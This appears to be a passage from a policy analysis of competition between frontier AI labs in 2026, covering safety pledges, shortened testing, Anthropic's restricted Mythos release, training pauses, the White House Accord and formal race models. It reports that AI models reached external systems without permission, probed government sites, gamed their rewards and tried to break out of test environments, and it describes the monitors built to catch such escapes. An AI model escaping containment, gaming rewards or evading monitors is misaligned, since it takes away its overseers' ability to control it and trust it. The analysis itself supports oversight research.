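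OpenAI's clause was stricter than Anthropic's old exception in one respect. OpenAI could respond only after a rival had released a dangerous system, while Anthropic could have acted when a rival was on course to build one. OpenAI has since published new safeguards for research, internal use and release, so its 2025 wording is a poor guide to what it would do now.

Under these clauses, if one lab releases a risky model, a second may relax its safeguards, and a third can then cite both as grounds for relaxing its own. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can relax its safeguards at each step, but that limit loosens whenever the rival relaxes its own.

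OpenAI's founding charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes this clause as evidence that OpenAI foresaw the danger of a race. The clause has had no visible effect on OpenAI's competition with Anthropic, and OpenAI can avoid it by deciding that its rival is not careful enough or not close enough to building it.

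### Other reasons for shorter tests

OpenAI's explanation, that automation makes testing faster, has become more plausible since 2025. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that searches for ways around the safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic wanted it to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding such weaknesses, and declared the goal met in October 2026, almost three months early. Such a system can replace weeks of human effort, but it doesn't help much when testers first have to work out what experiment to run, which was Apollo Research's difficulty with Opus 4.6.

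Smaller updates may also need less testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model as less capable than others the company had already assessed. This explanation fits Opus 4.6 poorly. The UK institute had less time with that model than with its predecessor, even though Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its newest models could do the work of a junior researcher.

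The total amount of safety work may have grown even as the last stage became shorter. OpenAI monitored GPT-6 Astra's activity during development and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. A count of the days that outsiders had with the model before release leaves out this work. A larger team can also do the same amount of work in less time. Fifty testers working for 12 days put in the same 600 person-days as ten testers working for 60 days, though the larger team may miss problems that take weeks to show up.

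All of these explanations could be true alongside competitive pressure. Telling them apart would require records that labs mostly keep private: planned and actual release dates, when each test began and ended, how many people and automated runs each involved, and when managers learned of a rival's plans.

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Automation | Testing takes fewer days but covers as much, whether or not a rival is near |
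| Smaller updates | Minor updates get short tests, and major ones still get long tests |
| Larger safety teams | Days fall, but person-days do not |
| Competitive pressure | Managers cut planned tests or move the release forward after learning of a rival's launch |

The last pattern would be the strongest evidence, especially if a lab cut short tests of a major model when its own safety staff wanted to finish them. A comparison of many releases would also need to account for labs often having their biggest improvements ready at about the same time, since they buy similar chips and read the same research.

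Embedded evaluators could collect this evidence if they saw internal schedules as well as models. But Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI's pilot falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Even with full access, the evaluators would need permission to publish dates that competitors would want to know.

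## What happened when a lab held back

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each either kept a model from the public or stopped part of their training. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies themselves, but many of the dates are public, so outsiders can check what competitors did next.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it decided against general release because of the model's "large increase in capabilities".

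Anthropic instead offered Mythos through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that could use it to fix important software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic (2026) named Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the first partners. The company planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model, then release models as capable as Mythos more widely. Willison, a programmer who wasn't among the trusted partners, thought the risks were credible and the extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

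In its investor memo the next day, OpenAI suggested that a shortage of compute might have influenced Anthropic's decision, citing the technology analyst Ben Thompson, The Edge Singapore reports. Anthropic maintained that it had acted purely for safety. *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that the accusation had intensified by May, partly because outside analysis suggested that Mythos might be less formidable than Anthropic had claimed.

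The compute explanation has some support. According to mythos.one, a personal website about the model, leaked material described Mythos as needing substantially more compute than Opus. Anthropic was already rationing Claude. The timing is also consistent with a delay caused only by a shortage of chips. The site dates the wider release to 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement and about a month after Anthropic rented Colossus 1.

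In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards, and Mythos 5, the same model without them. Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5 posed too great a cyber risk for public release, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. A shortage of chips does not explain this decision, because the two versions should need similar amounts of compute and a shortage would be a reason to restrict both.

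Anthropic kept separate access rules for Fable and Mythos after it had more chips. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted organisations, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. In October it opened Mythos 5.1 to more security professionals, who must apply for one of three levels of access.

OpenAI's later conduct also weakens its suggestion that Anthropic withheld Mythos because it was short of compute. OpenAI had told investors that it had more compute than Anthropic, yet it too restricted its most capable models once they became good at hacking. Security was therefore probably a genuine reason for withholding Mythos, though a shortage may have affected the timing.

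The shortage also meant that Anthropic gave up less by holding back. Its chips were already in use, so selling Mythos widely would have left fewer of them for existing customers. The company's run rate still rose by more than half between the end of March and late May. Withholding the model may even have attracted customers. *Release tension* (2026) describes an Asian bank whose board called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could get access.

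By the time that article appeared on 16 April, OpenAI was also restricting its latest model. It later limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, but Altman told staff that the US government had requested the limit and would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information's *Salesforce Employees Worry Over Anthropic’s Invasion of Slack*.

The government had already intervened against Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then decided that GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities. In early June, Trump had also signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-5.6 are therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's example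 persuaded it.

### The training pauses

All the training pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer and autumn of 2026 followed incidents in which models in testing or training reached external computer systems without permission. The pauses mainly affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the pauses disclosed in August.

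| Pause | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or use tools with internet access | Some work resumed fairly quickly; many Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks; the largest planned run stayed on hold with no end date |
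| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models, and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the training; some of it was still on hold at the end of August |
| OpenAI, September | One training run, then all training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |

OpenAI's August pause was also a response to concerns about Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. It expanded its tests and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, so OpenAI was acting on what the model might do.

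On 14 August, Anthropic argued that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Four days later, OpenAI announced its pause, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of the companies' usual roles.

The contrast was misleading, because in mid-August outsiders saw only one lab that had paused, when both probably had. Anthropic had reported its own incidents on 30 July, and the training pause that followed lasted several weeks, so part of its training was probably on hold when it published the report. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted Anthropic's earlier argument when the pause became public. The argument and the pause are not strictly contradictory, because the argument concerned the models' growing abilities and the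 pause gave Anthropic time to secure its training environments.

Anthropic said it stopped reinforcement learning only in its higher-risk environments, the simulated settings used to train models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote more broadly that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models, which could suggest that all such training stopped.

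OpenAI's September pause covered much more. The company had assumed that the model in one training run could not reach the live internet, and stopped the run when it learned this was wrong. It then decided to pause all similar work, according to a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates that wider decision to 25 September, so the full halt probably lasted about six days, and only the affected run stopped for eleven. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

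OpenAI kept releasing products while training was on hold. It released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September. A week later, it released GPT-6.1 Sol and announced a personal assistant at its developer conference. A lab can keep selling models it has already trained, so a short training pause affects customers only months later, if at all. Altman said the August pause would affect later releases, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

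OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for the cost. It did estimate that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors. If a lab previously used 120 units of compute to run models, it could now use only 100 of them for that, because monitoring would take the other 20. Over a year, it would lose a sixth of that work, or two months' worth, about four times what it would lose in a two-week pause. The comparison applies only to the monitored work, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its compute that is.

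Pausing probably benefited OpenAI too. Several safety leaders had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion privately at the time (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), so the delay did not mean going without new money.

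### Did a competitor take advantage?

Anthropic came closest to taking advantage of OpenAI's pause. It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, two days before OpenAI began its limited release of Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic was courting customers and trying to relax some of the safeguards it had introduced with the first Mythos and Fable models, while OpenAI was stressing the dangers. But Fable 5.1 must have been nearly finished when OpenAI announced the pause two weeks earlier, so Anthropic could at most have chosen the launch date in response.

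Competitors also had little chance to react during the shorter pauses. OpenAI wrote about the two-week August pause in the past tense, so most or all of it was probably over before anyone outside knew. Anthropic disclosed its pause after most of the training had resumed. The September halt became public while still in force but ended six days later. OpenAI's hold on its largest planned run gave competitors more time, because the company announced it on 18 August, while the run was still stopped, and set no end date.

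The quarterly results do not show an advantage either. OpenAI's revenue grew about 50 percent in the third quarter, slightly faster than Anthropic's. But customers were buying models that both companies had trained before the pauses, so these figures are weak evidence about the effects of lost research time.

OpenAI's two dated pauses total at most 25 days, but a loss of that size could still matter. A lab with a three-month lead would lose more than a quarter of it by standing still for 25 days while a competitor worked at full speed. OpenAI's actual loss was smaller because its researchers could continue other work and Anthropic had also paused some training. As of 2 September, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading labs that Nolan counted as having disclosed a pause, so Google may have had more to gain than Anthropic did.

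Release dates are too irregular to show whether a competitor exploited OpenAI's pause. The intervals between OpenAI's main releases in the year before Astra ranged from 29 to 133 days, so a two-week delay would not stand out. A competitor's internal records would be better evidence. If Google had brought a training run forward after 18 August, or put more chips on it, and its managers had given the pause as the reason, that would show an attempt to exploit it. Showing that the attempt worked would also require comparing both labs' unreleased models before and after the pause. Sales records could show whether customers changed suppliers because a model was late.

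### Asking to slow down together

No lab was offering to pause for long on its own, but some had begun to call for a way to coordinate a pause. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to do this globally. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight. By the end of August, Anthropic wanted the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible.

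In mid-August, OpenAI had no way of knowing that Anthropic had stopped some of its training, and Anthropic had to take OpenAI's word for what OpenAI had stopped. Verification matters because a lab that would gladly slow down if its competitors did can't act on that preference when it learns about their pauses only afterwards.

On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacked the tools to slow progress deliberately across the industry, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. A copy of the list made that day has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*). By the next day there were more than 1,200, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan,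 who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

The signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who had talked to many of the signers, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one. That made the statement easy for companies to support. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within hours, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

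Some people in the industry credited the statement with the August pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic gave other reasons, and OpenAI had begun stopping work in July, before the statement appeared. The statement may have made it easier for executives to admit to a pause, since many of their own staff had just said that slowing down might become necessary.

Slowing down alone would be especially awkward for Anthropic as a listed company. According to Basu, Anthropic warned investors in its leaked prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its technology while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. It has also told investors that it must increase revenue quickly to meet its compute commitments. A long delay that competitors did not match would put that growth at risk.

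### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators with access like an employee's could solve part of the verification problem. For METR's investigation of the July incidents, Anthropic agreed to give the group eight weeks, access to records from beyond the dates of the incidents, and permission for staff to share confidential information. An evaluator with such access could confirm that a training run had stopped and see when it resumed.

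Anthropic went further after Amodei's September promise, and in November he wrote that it had begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI started its own pilot the same month. These arrangements still leave the company in control. Anthropic and METR must both agree before the investigation can run longer than eight weeks, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's October assessment of its research speed. No agreement made public so far lets an evaluator order a lab to stop.

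### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Amodei, Musk, Pichai and Zuckerberg signed for their companies, Brockman for OpenAI and Huang for Nvidia. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the accord, which commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four "layers of controls and audits".

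| Layer | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways |
| Internal checking | To give a team the power to make sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| Outside assessment | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work |
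| Board oversight | To set up an independent committee of directors that receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company fixes problems |

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and accepted that it might "over time" make sense to turn the four layers into law. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that broke its promise would therefore risk embarrassment rather than a fine.

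The reported wording does not limit how fast a company may train or release models, so a lab could keep all its promises and still speed up. It sets no waiting period, no level of ability at which work must stop and no deadline for fixing a problem.

A few days earlier, Trump had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". In November he wrote that the accord had advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. That is a generous reading, because the signers promised an outside assessment of their controls but did not promise the assessor anything like an employee's access.

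The accord could still prevent some of the failures behind the pauses. In September, OpenAI discovered a gap in its network restrictions only after a model got through it. An outside assessor assigned to test the restrictions might have found the gap first, which would have given OpenAI less reason to stop training. In that case, the accord would make development safer without slowing it.

### What rivals copied and what they ignored

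Competitors have copied some safety practices. OpenAI followed Anthropic in admitting embedded evaluators, and both now use automated monitors to catch models that try to escape a test. The two labs built the monitors after similar incidents, so they may have done so independently. Evaluators and monitors require money and compute, but a lab can use them and still release its next model on time.

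OpenAI was less willing to follow Anthropic on customer data. In the summer, Anthropic decided to keep data for 30 days from customers who used its most capable models, because attackers can spread an attack over many requests that look harmless one at a time. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". Within days, OpenAI previewed a safety system that would not need to keep the data. OpenAI may have found a better method, but it was also offering business customers the privacy that Anthropic had just stopped providing.

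Anthropic's warning seems to have been at least partly right. Mowshowitz listed Fable's data retention rule among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, though no one has separated its effect from those of unpopular models and strong competition from OpenAI. The rule probably reduced Anthropic's sales, but the company still had more revenue than OpenAI that quarter.

OpenAI is the more likely example of a lab that lost ground after holding back. Its run rate stopped growing in October and November, when the effects of lost training time might have begun to appear, and its newest model had a poor reception. But a model can disappoint customers for many reasons, and nobody has shown that OpenAI would have built a better one without the pauses.

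Promises made in advance have mattered less than the circumstances. In February, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it promised to delay a dangerous model. *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (Axios, 2026) linked the change to competition. Six weeks later, Anthropic withheld Mythos anyway. OpenAI had pledged to pause development of any model that reached its "critical" level until it had better controls. When Astra approached that level, OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet its new security rules, and said it was rewriting the framework that contained the pledge. It began releasing Astra two days after rating it "critical".

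Anthropic also slowed some of its work before any incident. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and during the freeze it found problems in more than 10 percent of those in use.

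The freeze was probably worth the lost time. As an experiment, Anthropic later trained a model on 80 of its flawed environments. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. But the freeze didn't prevent the July incidents, which Anthropic thinks may have resulted partly from flaws it had missed.

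A pause after an incident is easier to justify than any of these earlier decisions. The lab has to repair its systems anyway, the public already knows something went wrong, and competitors with similar problems are less able to race ahead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, welcomed the pauses but told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Before an incident, managers have to weigh a certain delay against a harm that is only forecast. According to a New York Times report that Basu cites, OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

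## What race models and experiments show

Every frontier lab has several rivals, so nobody can observe how fast one would move without them. The pauses of 2026 were too short to show this. To study how much of the labs' speed comes from competition, researchers have built mathematical models, and at least one team has run an experiment with volunteers.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 specialists rated 24 risks. They ranked competitive dynamics among the five most severe. On average, they estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competition would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody added new safeguards, and 10 percent or less if companies and governments took pragmatic precautions. These estimates are opinions, and a financial loss of $100 billion, less than Anthropic owes Amazon under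 one contract, was enough to count as a catastrophe.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short model that later papers often refer to. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

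A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the extra risk costs it ε/n. The two are equal when

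s = μ / (en),

and if that comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams or more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions. A higher μ means more, because a team that skimps on safety gains little when capability mostly decides the race.

The table gives the chance of disaster at maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
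|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because teams can use it to decide when to take risks. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting precautions. A leader that can see a rival close behind must also cut precautions, because it stays ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead divided by e.

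Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams make a disaster less likely, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely beats many others. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams choose once and can't react to each other, and the first AI determines the outcome. The model measures lost safety rather than time saved, so it can't show how many months competition cuts from development.

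### Two reasons to hurry

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, does express the answer in months. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three labs during a "takeoff period" that starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5 percent of its compute on safety research and divides the rest between making models more capable and serving customers. Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs decide.

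If a lab spends x percent of its compute on capability research, it finishes after T months. With Gan's numbers, the arrival equation is

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

The reference case is a lab that uses 50 percent of its compute for research and takes 18 months. The square root comes from assuming that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. The powers of two account for growth in total compute, which doubles the pace every 12 months if the share used for research stays fixed.

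Suppose a lab halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent. The bracket is 2.83 − 1 = 1.83. Multiplying it by √2 gives 2.59, and adding 1 gives 3.59. Since 3.59 is 2 to the power 1.84, the lab finishes after 12 × 1.84 = 22.1 months. Halving the research compute delays the lab by only about four months because a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

In the model, delay also lowers the chance of a catastrophe, which is 75 percent at full speed. Each extra year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds, which more than offsets the longer exposure.

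The labs still hurry, for two reasons. First, the lab that arrives first is more likely to win a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against any one rival by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of both rivals wins 55 percent of the time instead of a third. If all three arrived a year earlier, nobody's odds would change. Second, hurrying adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three businesses, but a lab deciding alone ignores the two thirds of the loss that would fall on its rivals.

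Gan measures the effect by calculating how much a month's delay must reduce the accumulated hazard before a lab accepts it. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all three labs to maximise their joint profit, this threshold is 0.25 percent, the monthly cost of waiting for profits. A racing lab ignores its rivals' losses, which adds 0.5 percentage points, and competes for the prize, which adds another 7.5. It therefore rejects any delay that reduces the hazard by less than about 8.3 percent a month.

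| | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Racing labs finish 51 months sooner than labs under the common rule. If Gan removes the prize first, it accounts for 37 of those months. If he instead keeps the prize but has the labs count all the danger they add, they choose a research share of 3.1 percent and finish in about 37 months by the arrival equation. Removing the prize then accounts for the remaining 32 months of the difference. The order matters much more for catastrophe risk, where the prize accounts for 91 percent of the difference if Gan removes it first and 39 percent if he removes it second.

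The common rule leaves out customers who would have to wait for better models and people outside the industry whom a catastrophe would harm, so the 69-month figure isn't a recommendation. The case with a 12-month limit is closer to Amodei's hope of gaining an extra year or two, and it leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

### When one lab slows, or all of them accept audits

If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent and finish about two months later. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. Most of that improvement comes from the restrained lab itself, since the risk would have fallen to about 61 percent even if its rivals had not responded.

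Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, whose signers promised controls and audits but no limit on speed. Each lab's reasons for hurrying stay the same, so the race doesn't slow. The audits could still make the race safer if they led labs to do more safety work. If labs devote 25 percent of compute to safety instead of 5, the risk under racing falls to 54 percent, slightly more than one lab's drastic restraint achieves. The labs respond by raising their research share to 75 percent and finish in about 16 months.

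In the model, these labs stop serving customers because research and safety use all their compute. They can do this because the model leaves out customer revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI need that revenue to pay their suppliers, so they probably couldn't respond so strongly. The Accord also doesn't require labs to spend 25 percent, or any other share, on safety.

### What the 18 months can prove

Gan built the racing labs' speed into the model. He took the 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and assumed the 50 percent research share. He then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose that share, and a 25 percent target would have led him to set a weaker contest. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be if it drives the labs' speed, but it doesn't provide independent evidence that competition causes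 that speed.

The fitted contest includes the effect of any other reason labs have to hurry, such as impatience. Gan assumes that labs discount future profits by 3 percent a year. If they discounted them by 33 percent a year, or 2.75 percent a month, three labs that ignored each other's losses would accept a month's delay only if it reduced the hazard by at least 3 × 2.75 = 8.25 percent. That is the same threshold as in the racing case, but without any prize for arriving early. The common rule would then take about 37 months instead of 69. A return of 33 percent a year is high, but investors in a loss-making start-up might well want it.

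The result also depends on how risky full-speed development is. If it carries a 25 percent risk, the common rule allows a research share of 0.72 percent, which means about 48 months by the arrival equation. The contest then explains 44 percent of the difference in risk, averaged over both orders, compared with 65 percent in the main case. Below a risk of about 12 percent, no contest of any strength reproduces the 50 percent share, because labs would exceed it even without a prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys didn't ask about a rapid takeoff, which he thinks should carry a higher risk. However, someone who accepts the survey figures can't use this calibration to attribute the risk to the prize.

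The reports Heim cited, in which research and development takes about 60 percent of compute, make a 50 percent share plausible, but they don't show that competition causes it, because a lab with no rivals might also use that much of its compute to develop its next product. A stronger test would be whether labs move compute from serving customers to research when a rival catches up, and move it back when they regain a lead.

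### Can rivals slow down without a rule?

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it, so the labs can't reward or punish each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop their technology at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and it becomes more likely as the gap widens.

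When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research, and a race in which both always go at full speed is no longer stable. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are stable. Pacing doesn't require either firm to care about anyone else, since a disaster would end its own profits too.

In one of the paper's examples, firms can keep racing even though both would prefer that they both pace. Safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and the danger is in the intermediate range. Measured against current profits, each firm gets 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340, so it keeps racing unless it expects its rival to slow down too.

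Unlike in Gan's result, the industry's speed here depends on what the firms expect of each other, even when the technology and danger are the same. This makes hidden progress important. With the same numbers and a constant hazard, a firm that secretly speeds up gets 0.345 if its rival notices immediately and almost 0.417 if the rival takes very long to notice. A firm that keeps pacing gets 0.400, so cheating becomes worthwhile once detection is slow enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay.

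In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, knowing a rival's progress usually made the race more dangerous. Teams in that model decide only once, so they can use this information only to judge how much risk to take, whereas firms that compete repeatedly can use it to catch cheating. Frontier labs release models every few months and watch each other constantly, so a repeated race describes them better, at least until one of them thinks the next model will decide the outcome. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, similarly finds that verification slows the race during development but causes instability near the end.

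Transparency can backfire earlier too. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm advances at full speed until it stops for good. If firms learn of a rival's stop too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, but with faster news a firm may prefer to wait for its rival to stop first. When firms only partly trust each other to be rational, modestly improving transparency can make an early stop harder to sustain, although a large enough improvement makes it possible again.

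The paper opens with statements that fit the intermediate range. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. He replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Their answers committed them to little, since nobody was offering them the agreement.

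Gan's model includes a more extreme form of openness, in which every lab publishes its findings as soon as it makes them. No lab could then get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also informs foreign competitors.

### Where the predictions conflict

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A catastrophe would harm a firm just as much if it had dropped out, so firms "may as well participate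 and hope to be the one that wins", as Dziuda put it in a summary from her university (UChicago Harris, 2026).

Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development. It can still lower the risk when the number of firms is below the same cutoff, because some of the extra resources go to safety, but above the cutoff it raises the risk. The labs' large compute orders could therefore make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on how many serious competitors there are.

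The models differ on how rivals respond when one lab slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect competitors to slow down as well if the lab's promise is credible. In Fudenberg and Koh's intermediate range, the rival may pace itself or race. In Gan's model, the response to a small cut depends on the ratio of the prize to the value a lab would keep if it lost. With three labs, rivals slow down if that ratio is above three and speed up if it is below three. Gan's main case assumes a ratio of exactly three, so rivals hardly react to a small cut.

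The models also conflict on the effect of adding labs. In Gan's main setup, two racing labs take 28 months and four take less than 15. But Polborn (2025), who later co-wrote the AGI paper, reached the opposite conclusion in an earlier race model, where having two competitors creates the danger and adding more makes everyone less reckless. The case for merging labs to make AI safer therefore depends on which model describes the industry.

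### An experiment on falling behind

Race models assume that people respond to incentives in a particular way. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid 338 volunteers, recruited online, to race in pairs. Each player took the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. Races lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players did not know in advance when they would end.

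The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players shared them. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They found no difference. Players' general attitude to risk, measured in an earlier task, didn't predict their choices.

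The payoffs may help explain the first result, because a little risk-taking had a high payoff in every group. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays safe, a player who also always plays safe shares the prize and ends with 59 points. A player who takes one unsafe step wins the whole prize, for a total of about 110 points. In the 90 percent group, that step carries a 10 percent risk of a setback, which lowers the average total to about 99 points.

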